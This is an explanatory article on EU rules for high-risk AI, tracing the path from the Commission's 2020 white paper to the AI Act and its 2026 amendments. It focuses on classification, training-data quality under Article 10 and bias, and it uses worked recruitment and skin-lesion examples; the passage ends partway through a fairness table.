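# Training data, transparency and liability for high-risk AI in EU law, from the 2020 white paper to the AI Act

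## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and how did it become law?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. The Act covers all sectors of the economy and sets rules according to the risk an AI system poses. It bans a small number of practices, imposes detailed duties on a larger group of "high-risk" systems, requires simple disclosures for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Many of the duties on high-risk systems go back to the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 19 February 2020. In it the Commission proposed rules on the data developers use to train AI systems, the records they keep and the information they give to users and the public. The Commission also asked who should be liable for harm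 that AI causes, which EU lawmakers later took up in separate legislation.

A European Commission white paper sets out ideas for action in a policy area and invites comment, but it is not legally binding. A law requires a formal legislative proposal from the Commission, and the European Parliament (elected members) and the Council (the governments of the member states) must then agree on a text. The Commission's consultation page described the 2020 white paper as offering "policy options". The paper itself uses tentative wording throughout, such as requirements that "could be envisaged" or "could be considered".

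### Why the Commission acted

The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the AI Act back to the Commission's 2018 AI strategy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, had only just begun to apply, and the Commission planned no further regulation. Instead it appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write voluntary ethics guidelines. According to Smuha, the Commission later decided to legislate because the group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties and some companies wanted legal certainty.

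The expert group published its guidelines in April 2019, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a checklist for companies. More than 350 organisations tested the checklist in the second half of that year and sent comments. According to the white paper, whose text appears among the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), a key result was that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements but in many economic sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Traceability here means being able to reconstruct from records how a developer built a system, on which data, and what the system did in use.

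That finding, which became important later, came from feedback on a checklist, and the Commission neither named nor counted the sectors. The legal analysis elsewhere in the white paper is more specific and easier to check. EU product safety law applied to products and in principle not to services, so it did not cover a health or financial service that relied on AI. It was unclear whether the law covered software sold on its own, except in sectors with explicit rules, such as medical devices. The law also focused on the point when a product goes on sale, although a software update or further learning can change an AI product afterwards. It placed responsibility on the producer, which left it unclear who was responsible if another company added the AI later.

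The Commission also argued that new duties to keep records and give information would help to enforce existing rights. EU law against discrimination, for instance, already applied to decisions made with AI. But many systems were opaque, which made it hard for the people affected, and for the authorities, to find out how a decision had been made and whether it had broken the law.

Member states had meanwhile started to act on their own. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. Denmark had launched a prototype Data Ethics Seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. The European Commission feared that companies would soon face different rules in each country. Smuha counts this fear as one of the two main motives for the eventual Act, along with the gaps in protection.

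### The 2020 tests for high risk

The Commission proposed limiting the new duties to high-risk applications to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially on small companies. An application would generally have to meet two tests to count as high-risk.

The first test was whether the AI was used in a sector where significant risks were to be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission would have the list reviewed periodically. The white paper's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security. The second test concerned the particular use, because many uses are harmless even in a risky sector. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare might well be on the list, but a flaw in the scheduling would not normally justify legislation. Signs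 of a risky use were legal or similarly significant effects on a person or company, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, and effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

Two groups of applications would count as high-risk whatever the sector. One was AI for recruitment, together with AI in situations affecting workers' rights. The Commission justified this by the importance of work to individuals and by existing EU law on equality in employment. There is a practical reason as well, since every sector hires people and a list of sectors would catch recruitment only by accident. The other group was remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance technology. Remote biometric identification means establishing who several people are, at a distance and in a public space, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. (Unlocking a phone with one's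 own face is authentication, which the Commission treated separately.)

Two examples show how these tests would have worked. The first is a tool that compares applicants' CVs with a job description and ranks the applicants for the recruiter. The main danger is discrimination, because the tool may push women or people with disabilities down the list if past hiring decisions did the same. Under the 2020 plan, it would have been high-risk through the recruitment exception, whatever the sector. The second is software that analyses a photograph of a mole and indicates whether the mole looks cancerous. Here the danger is physical injury, for example if the software classes a melanoma as harmless and the patient goes untreated. This software would very probably have qualified too, because healthcare was the Commission's first example of a risky sector and a use that poses a risk of injury or death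 meets the second test.

For applications that did qualify, the Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

- training data: data sets broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous situations and prohibited discrimination, with protection for personal data
- data and record-keeping: records of the data sets and of the methods for building and testing the system, and in some cases the data sets themselves
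- information to be provided: what the system can and cannot do, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine
- robustness and accuracy: reliable behaviour, reproducible results and resistance to errors and attacks
- human oversight: a suitable degree of human involvement, from approval of each decision to a stop button
- specific requirements for particular applications, above all remote biometric identification

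The Commission made few concrete proposals on remote biometric identification. It noted that data protection law already allowed this only under strict conditions, and announced a broad European debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify its use in public places.

The Commission also proposed that each duty should fall on the actor best placed to deal with the risk. A developer can address risks that arise during development but has less control over later use, so duties concerning use should fall on the "deployer". The AI Act keeps this division and defines both roles. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for a professional purpose. For the ranking tool, the software company is the provider and the employer that screens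 applicants with it is the deployer. An employer that builds its own ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name is both. For the skin software, the deployer may be a clinic. The duties are meant to protect the job applicant and the patient, who are neither providers nor deployers.

High-risk applications would have to be checked against at least some of the requirements before reaching the market, a process EU law calls a conformity assessment. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for all other applications.

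### The public consultation

The Commission opened the white paper to comment, with an online survey, on the day it was published. The white paper gave 19 May 2020 as the closing date, but the consultation ran until 14 June, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) results page. The survey covered support for AI in the European economy, the options for regulation, and safety and liability. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from a European electronics industry association that had taken part, reports over 1,250 replies, counting both survey submissions and separate position papers.

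According to the Commission's summary report, 42% of respondents asked for a new regulatory framework for AI, 33% thought existing legislation might need changes to close the gaps, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, and they included companies, associations and campaigning organisations with a direct stake, so the results cannot be treated as a survey of the European public.

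### From the white paper to the AI Act

In April 2021 the Commission published the first formal draft of the law, COM(2021) 206. It departed from the white paper on the central point, replacing the two tests for high-risk AI with two routes into the high-risk class, one through existing product safety law and one through a list of specific uses. Both routes remain in the Act.

Parliament and Council disagreed on many points, including the law's scope and enforcement, and reached a compromise only in December 2023. They signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Smuha describes it as essentially product safety legislation, because it treats an AI system as a product that must meet European requirements before sale. Some of its content has no counterpart in the white paper's six requirements. The lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform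 many tasks and serve as the basis for many systems. The 2021 proposal had no such chapter, and Smuha attributes its addition to the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Act also prohibits some uses of AI, including, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places, which the white paper had left open for debate.

Parliament and the Council amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start. Lawmakers said they postponed these duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible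 authorities. They also made substantive changes, including one to the definition of high risk.

### How the AI Act defines high risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the Act's two routes to high-risk status. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk because of how they can affect people's rights and lives. An AI system can also become high-risk through its role in a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

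#### Listed uses: Annex III

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* begins with biometrics. The other areas are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. These look like the sectors of 2020, but they work differently. Within each area the annex names particular uses, and a use outside the list is not high-risk by this route, however serious its effects. The general criteria of the white paper, such as effects that people cannot reasonably avoid, no longer decide individual cases. A company can read the list and know roughly where it stands. The price is that a new and dangerous use stays outside until someone amends the annex.

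A system on the list can still escape. Under Article 6(3) it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. One of four conditions must apply:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
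- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning they automatically process personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The 2021 proposal contained no such exemption.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document the assessment before selling the system, and it must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the documentation. The 2026 amending regulation shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

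The ranking tool falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI for the recruitment or selection of people. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its draft guidelines on classification, gives an almost identical tool as its first example. That software compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores or a "top 5". The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters may review and override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input for their decision. An employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by leaving the final decision to a human. A tool that scores individual people on their skills and competencies will also usually be profiling them, which rules out the exemption.

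Other recruitment software is not classed as high-risk. The Commission's examples are a system that schedules interviews, one that checks a professional licence against an official register, and one that audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data. The Commission reasoned similarly in 2020 about the hospital's appointment system. But it also proposed then that recruitment AI would "always" be high-risk, which would have covered the interview scheduler, so the Act is narrower than the white paper on recruitment. The Commission still reads "recruitment" broadly enough to include software that decides which social media users see a job advertisement, since people cannot apply for jobs they never hear about, but not software that candidates use to improve their own CVs.

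The worked examples are the Commission's interpretation and are not binding. Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, and its page on the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* listed 23 July as the deadline for comments.

#### Regulated products: Annex I

An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check of the product by an independent organisation. Annex I covers toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. The 2020 tests had no equivalent route. For an AI component in a lift or a toy to count as high-risk, its sector would have had to be on the list of risky sectors,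 whereas now its status depends largely on the existing safety law for lifts or toys.

The second condition is complicated by product laws that let a manufacturer skip the independent check if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give those who apply them a presumption of compliance. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission takes the view that such a product remains high-risk however the manufacturer chooses to prove compliance. The recitals of the amending regulation, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, confirm that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to call in an independent body if the product law offers another way to prove compliance.

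The first question for the skin-lesion software is whether it is a medical device, which depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. Software for medical purposes is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation, as the Commission had already noted in a footnote to the white paper. An app sold only to help people photograph their skin and file the pictures might not be. The Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions belongs at least in class IIa, and moves up to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration of health, or death. Because a missed melanoma can kill, the skin-lesion software may well fall into one of the higher classes.

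The device's exact medical class makes no difference under the AI Act. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced joint guidance on medical AI that EU bodies issued in June 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces a table from the guidance in which devices of classes IIa, IIb and III all require an independent body and meet the high-risk conditions. The skin software is therefore high-risk today by the product route. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an August 2026 guide for manufacturers, adds that the AI Act does not change a device's medical class.

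#### The narrowed "safety component"

The most disputed term in the product route is "safety component". The 2024 text covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. It did not define "safety function". In 2026, EU lawmakers concluded that this vagueness risked including systems that posed no such danger, and made three changes.

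First, a component now fulfils a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Second, a new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Third, under paragraph 1c, an independent check no longer counts towards the second condition if the law requires it only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals.

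How much this narrows the class is debatable. Under paragraph 1b, an excluded system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's draft guidelines still quote the old definition, but they already give "safety function" the same meaning as the new text. In their example, an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance serves energy efficiency, which is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or an explosion. Software that merely plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause discomfort or a higher bill. The amended rules appear to produce the same result in both cases.

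The scope seems most likely to narrow in marginal cases. Products that need an independent check solely because of radio interference are no longer included. The definition still mentions danger to property, but paragraph 1b covers only health and safety, so it is unclear how the rules treat an optimisation system whose failure would wreck a building's pipes but hurt nobody. Authorities or courts will have to decide which provision prevails.

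None of this affects the skin-lesion software, because it is itself the medical device and not a component of one. But the amending regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give protection equivalent to the AI Act's. The Commission may then limit individual duties under the Act for those products. The software would remain high-risk, but its manufacturer might have fewer duties under the Act.

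### When the rules apply

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists product laws. A law's section determines how much of the AI Act applies directly.

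| Route into the high-risk class | Examples | Where the duties come from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Ranking job applicants, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A products | Medical devices such as skin-lesion software, toys, lifts | AI Act together with the product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B products | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Mainly the product law, which is to take up the AI Act's requirements | Classification rules from 2 August 2028; AI requirements for machinery due by the same day |

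The Act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the date the Act should be fully effective.

Even after these dates, many systems already in use will stay outside the high-risk duties. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals to the 2026 regulation, once one unit has lawfully gone on sale, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company that brings its ranking tool to market in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to new employers in 2029. Software rarely goes that long without updates, so much will depend on which updates count as a significant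 change. For systems intended for use by public authorities, such as a ranking tool for a public employment service, the protection for older versions ends on 2 August 2030.

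## What must the training data cover?

Software that learns from examples tends to fail on cases missing from those examples. The European Commission's white paper therefore proposed that developers train high-risk systems on data sets broad enough to "cover all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations". For the skin-lesion software, those scenarios would include melanomas with little or no pigment, which are rare and look nothing like the typical dark mole. The Commission sought only "reasonable assurances" of safety. It separately proposed "sufficiently representative" data sets that reflect gender, ethnicity and similar characteristics, to prevent discrimination.

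Both ideas fed into Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers training, validation and testing data, whereas the white paper's safety proposal covered only training data. The Act's definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. Developers use training data to fit the model, which means adjusting the software's internal values until its answers match the examples. They use validation data to tune that process and to notice when the software has merely memorised its examples. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale. Omitting testing data was a weakness in the white paper's proposal, because a gap in the training data may make the software worse for some patients, and the provider won't find out if the testing data have the same gap.

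### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The 2021 proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No provider could have met this standard if it were read literally. Pathologists who examine the same tissue sometimes disagree about whether it is melanoma, so any large collection of skin images will contain some wrong diagnoses. No collection will contain every form a melanoma can take, either. A recital in the same proposal was milder and related data quality to the system's intended purpose, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

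Governments and businesses both pushed for softer wording. The Council said its December 2022 position made some requirements more technically feasible and less burdensome, and gave data quality as an example. Polish Confederation Lewiatan's *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), an employers' paper for the final negotiations, argued more generally against "unrealistic, prescriptive requirements" and for rules that follow a system's intended purpose. Parliament had its own milder version by June 2023, but Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act Data Governance*, a law firm's advice to companies, warned that even that wording might be technically demanding. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three institutions' drafts side by side. The final text combines the Council's "to the best extent possible" with Parliament's "sufficiently representative" and its reference to intended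 purpose.

| Text | Representative | Free of errors | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2020 | "Sufficiently" | No requirement | All scenarios needed to avoid danger |
| 2021 proposal | Yes, without qualification | Yes, without qualification | Yes, without qualification |
| Council, December 2022 | Yes, without qualification | "To the best extent possible" | "To the best extent possible" |
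| Parliament, June 2023 | "Sufficiently" | "Appropriately vetted for errors" | As far as possible, for the intended purpose |
| AI Act, 2024 | "Sufficiently" | "To the best extent possible" | "To the best extent possible", for the intended purpose |

The 2026 amending regulation left this standard alone. (The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which carries the current text, opens with a non-binding summary that still calls for data "free of errors". The law is less strict than that.)

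*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treats the word "sufficiently" as an attempt to narrow the duty and warns of legal uncertainty.

The 2026 paper was discussing Parliament's negotiating text, but the Act kept the word "sufficiently". The Act is weaker than the 2021 proposal, but the comparison with the white paper is mixed. The Commission had written "sufficiently" there too. The Act adds a duty to reduce errors and also covers testing data, but it drops the explicit link between the breadth of the data and dangerous situations. "To the best extent possible" may also be stricter than it looks. The Act says "possible" rather than "reasonable", so a provider that could have corrected wrong diagnoses in its images may struggle to argue that the work cost too much. Courts have not decided this, because the duty does not yet apply.

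Flexible wording also makes compliance harder to check. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole data set to judge whether training data are representative, and current disclosure rules do not require providers to disclose either. This is a serious obstacle for outside researchers, but it matters less for the national authorities that enforce the Act, which can demand the data sets from the provider under Article 74.

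### How providers must handle the data

Article 10(2) requires the provider's data management practices to suit the system's intended purpose and to cover a list of topics, from design choices to gaps in the data. As *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out, Article 10 applies whether or not the data are personal, so it covers, for example, sensor readings from a power grid. Two of the listed topics concern bias, for which there are further rules on sensitive data.

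The article does not explain "relevant design choices". They presumably include whether the skin-lesion software judges a single photograph or compares several taken months apart, because each design needs different data. The provider must also deal with the origin of the data, how they were collected and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, asked 14 practitioners in the EU what they would do with a promising data set of unclear origin. Several would block it until someone had clarified the source, while one might experiment with it anyway, "just to see if it helps".

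Data preparation includes labelling, cleaning and updating. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "melanoma" or "harmless", and recital 67 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the quality standard to labels too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) suggests that labels can matter more than coverage. The researchers trained software on a public collection of skin photographs and measured how often it recognised a skin condition in people who had one. With the original data, it recognised the condition 9 percentage points less often in dark-skinned people than in light-skinned people. Removing every dark-skinned person from the training data widened the gap only to 11 points, a statistically insignificant change. When the researchers instead relabelled a fifth of the dark-skinned people's positive cases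 as negative, the gap grew to 16 points, and when they relabelled all of those cases, it grew to 28.

Coverage still matters. On chest X-rays, leaving women out of the training data raised the gap between men and women from 1 point to 6, which was statistically significant. A small gap can also mean that the software is equally poor for everyone. But the results suggest that a provider should check the diagnoses before adding photographs of a neglected group. Ceccon and colleagues could measure these effects only because they kept the disadvantaged groups in the test data.

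Providers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data measure. If the CV-ranking tool learns from past hiring decisions, its data show whom recruiters chose rather than who did the job well. Less obviously, the skin-lesion software's labels tend to rest on different kinds of evidence. Doctors usually remove and analyse only moles that look suspicious, so a "melanoma" label tends to rest on a laboratory result, while a "harmless" label often rests on a doctor's visual examination.

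Finally, the provider has to assess whether enough suitable data are available, identify any gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, and work out how to address them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which derives a list of risks from the Act's requirements, links this assessment to the risk of an inappropriate quantity of data. If a gap prevents compliance, the provider must deal with it before it can lawfully sell the system.

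### The setting in which people will use the system

Under Article 10(4), data sets must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. For the skin-lesion software, this could mean:

- geographical: the skin types and sun exposure of patients in the countries where clinics will use it
- contextual: images from a clinic's specialist camera, or from a phone in a badly lit bathroom
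- behavioural: the way patients hold the camera and which moles they choose to photograph
- functional: whether the software sorts patients for referral or gives a dermatologist a second opinion

The rule does not require data to come from Europe, so images from Australia may be suitable if they match the patients and cameras in the European clinics. The geographical setting also matters for a CV-ranking tool, because a tool trained on German applications may not recognise the value of a Portuguese vocational certificate.

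A provider may combine several data sets to meet the standard, which helps if no single hospital has enough images of a rare condition. However, hospitals may be unwilling or unable to share patient data. Recital 69 mentions a technical alternative in which the developer brings the algorithm to the data and trains it there, without copying the raw data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this recital in its guidance for recruitment systems.

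Some AI systems involve no training. For these, Article 10(6) applies the data rules only to the testing data. If a diagnostic program reasons from medical knowledge that dermatologists have encoded by hand, the images its provider uses to test it must still meet those rules.

Article 10 is less suited to systems that keep learning after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it presumes a finite data set that the provider can examine before deployment. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, may go on collecting data that shape its behaviour. The Act requires continuous risk management, but the paper argues that this is insufficient unless control of the data is equally continuous. This criticism is more serious for a recruitment agent that learns from each employer's decisions than for skin-lesion software that stays fixed between updates, where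 it has little force.

### A representative test set that is too small

Suppose 2% of the intended patients for the skin-lesion software have very dark skin. The provider assembles a test set of 2,000 images, and 40 of them, or 2%, come from this group, matching the group's share of patients. The software misjudges 4 of the 40 images, an error rate of 10%.

With so few images, the true error rate for the group could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, using a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

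(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate (0.1), n is the number of images (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from roughly 4% to 23%, so the software may be wrong about as few as one in 25 images from this group or as many as almost one in four.

The problem barely shows in the overall result. If the software misjudges 5% of the other 1,960 images, its error rate for the whole test set is 5.1%. Even if it judged all 40 images correctly, the confidence interval for its error rate on such images would still extend to almost 9%. The uncertainty is greater still for missed melanomas, the most dangerous mistake. If 5 of the 40 images show a melanoma and the software misses one, the interval for the share it misses runs from about 4% to 62%.

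With 400 images from the group and the same 10% error rate, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 13%. A test set with the same proportions as the patient population would need 20,000 images to include that many. Adding 360 images from the group alone would require fewer new images. The group's results can then be reported separately and given a 2% weight in the overall figure. The test set would no longer match the patient population, but it would provide much better evidence about the group's safety.

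Article 10(3) allows this approach because it requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Article 9(8) adds that providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, but the Act does not specify what the thresholds should be. If the provider had required the whole interval to lie below 15%, the result from 40 images would fail and the result from 400 would pass.

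In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine melanoma software under the Act and note that several images may come from the same patient. The Wilson formula assumes independent images, so if the 40 images show moles on only a dozen people, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A developer who wants the right proportions of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once needs a very large data set or must compromise. A compromise may preserve the shares of women and of Black patients but leave too few Black women to assess.

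### Do "representative" and "complete" have a fixed meaning?

One objection to Article 10 is that its key terms have no settled technical definition. The 2,000 images are representative if that means having the right proportions, but not if it means having enough cases from each group to support a conclusion. "Complete" is ambiguous too. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) observes that data engineers often apply the word to individual records, whereas the Act is also concerned with coverage of the population. A table that included only light-skinned patients would be complete by the engineers' definition if it had no empty fields.

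Arguably, the system's intended purpose determines what the training data must cover. The Act defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that sells software for adult patients at Finnish dermatology clinics can therefore compare its data with those clinics' adult patients and cameras, and the data need not include children.

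Aviation offers a way to make "representative" and "complete" testable. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies planned guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The developer first specifies the system's operating conditions, then the expected distribution of each relevant variable, and uses statistical tests to check whether the data fit. The test data must also cover the whole range of operating conditions.

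Coverage is harder to check for people than for physical conditions. An aircraft developer can measure distance and speed, but a hospital may hold no record of its patients' skin type. A system's intended purpose identifies the relevant population, but it doesn't determine how many cases are enough or how much error is tolerable. A planned European standard on data sets may help, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave such value judgements to providers.

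Providers may also define the intended purpose to suit the data they have. A company with too few images of dark skin could exclude dark-skinned patients from the intended purpose. It could not hide that exclusion in the small print while advertising the software for everyone, because sales materials help define the intended purpose and its risk management must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. An honest and consistent exclusion might satisfy Article 10, but those patients would then have to do without the software. The intended purpose therefore gives the terms a usable meaning but leaves the provider considerable discretion.

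### How developers deal with data quality in practice

Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, starting in November 2024. About two-thirds said they filled in missing values and half said they checked data for accuracy, while 43% reported missing critical values as a problem. Filling in missing values, such as a patient's age, can complete existing records but cannot add patients who were never in the data. The most common reason for working on data quality, given by 68%, was its effect on the model's performance. This only partly matches the Act's aims, because a model can perform better on average and still give poor results for a small group.

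Wang and Groth's interviews, held between April and December 2025, give examples of this conflict. Participants described models that did well on average but much worse for specific groups. Fixing these models could require new data, which was hard to justify under tight deadlines. "It becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision," one engineer said. Another participant said that the teams that first process the data "don't always know what actually matters for the model", which makes it hard for them to notice when something important is missing.

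Neither study measures compliance with Article 10. The duties did not yet apply, many survey respondents were not working on high-risk systems, and the researchers recruited participants largely through professional networks. Large companies were also over-represented in both samples, and smaller providers may find the work harder. Several interviewees had built their own data-checking tools because nothing on the market met their needs, and some noted that only large organisations could afford to do so.

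## How do the rules deal with discrimination, and may sensitive data be used to find it?

EU law prohibited discrimination long before it regulated AI. Several directives together cover six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Protection is widest at work, where all six apply. In its white paper, the European Commission acknowledged that people are biased too, but warned that the same bias in an AI system "could have a much larger effect", because one system can affect many more people than one recruiter can. It therefore proposed that developers of high-risk AI take "reasonable measures" to avoid prohibited discrimination, in particular by using data sets that properly reflect gender, ethnicity and the other grounds.

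### The two studies the Commission cited

The Commission cited two studies of bias in AI. Both predate the white paper, so they help explain why the Commission acted, but they do not show how today's products perform.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two photo collections used to evaluate facial analysis software had lighter skin. They then assembled a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. In April and May 2017, the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

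The overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%. For darker-skinned women they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, while for lighter-skinned men they never exceeded 0.8%. Looking at skin colour alone would have hidden much of the problem, since Face++ had an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women but only 0.7% for darker-skinned men. Poor photographs did not fully explain the gap, because it also appeared among the South African portraits, which were similar in quality to the European ones. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the study could not show that unbalanced data caused the errors.

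Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019), in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, studied predictions of reoffending in Catalonia. Their data covered 4,753 young people who had completed a sentence in the juvenile justice system in 2010. For 855 of them, professionals had filled in SAVRY, a structured risk assessment with 24 risk factors and six protective factors. The researchers trained their own models on this smaller group and checked who had reoffended by the end of 2015.

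The best model was somewhat more accurate than SAVRY's total score. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would rank the reoffender as higher risk about 71% of the time, compared with 64% for SAVRY. But among young people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly classed foreigners as high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. SAVRY was fairer in general, although its total score also produced more false alarms for young people from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa.

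Tolan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to different reoffending rates in the data, 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards. These rates may be misleading because the study counted rearrests, and police may watch some groups more closely than others. Removing nationality from the data did not solve the problem, because models that used only the SAVRY assessments still produced unequal results for young people from the Maghreb. In later experiments, Miron and Tolan found that methods for countering the causes of such gaps did not guarantee fair outcomes.

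The Commission summarised the Catalan study as evidence of "gender and racial bias", although the study compared sexes and nationalities, and nationality is not one of the six grounds. The study also shows a weakness in the Commission's proposal. The Catalan data included foreigners, but the problem was what the data recorded about them, and a more representative data set would not have changed that.

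### The duty to look for bias

The AI Act requires more than representative data. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. The 2021 proposal contained only the duty to examine.

The duty covers biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The white paper's proposal on representative data had mentioned only prohibited discrimination. Under the wider wording, if the skin-lesion software misses more melanomas on dark skin, the provider must respond even if the difference is not unlawful discrimination, because it endangers patients' health.

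Providers must pay special attention to feedback loops, in which a system's output influences its later input. If the CV-ranking tool slightly favours men, the employer hires more men. The next version then learns from those hires that successful applicants tend to be male, so the bias can grow with each version.

The duty covers only the data. A tool may also treat people unfairly because of a design choice such as the pass mark, which falls under the provider's general duty to manage risks. The provider must "mitigate" bias but need not eliminate it. The Act does not define bias or specify how to measure fairness, so the provider has to choose a measure, and that choice can determine whether it finds any bias.

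### Two measures of fairness in recruitment

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer that invites to an interview everyone the CV-ranking tool selects. The provider knows which applicants are qualified and compares the tool's results for men and women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 160 | 64 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20 | 16 |
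| Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 20% |
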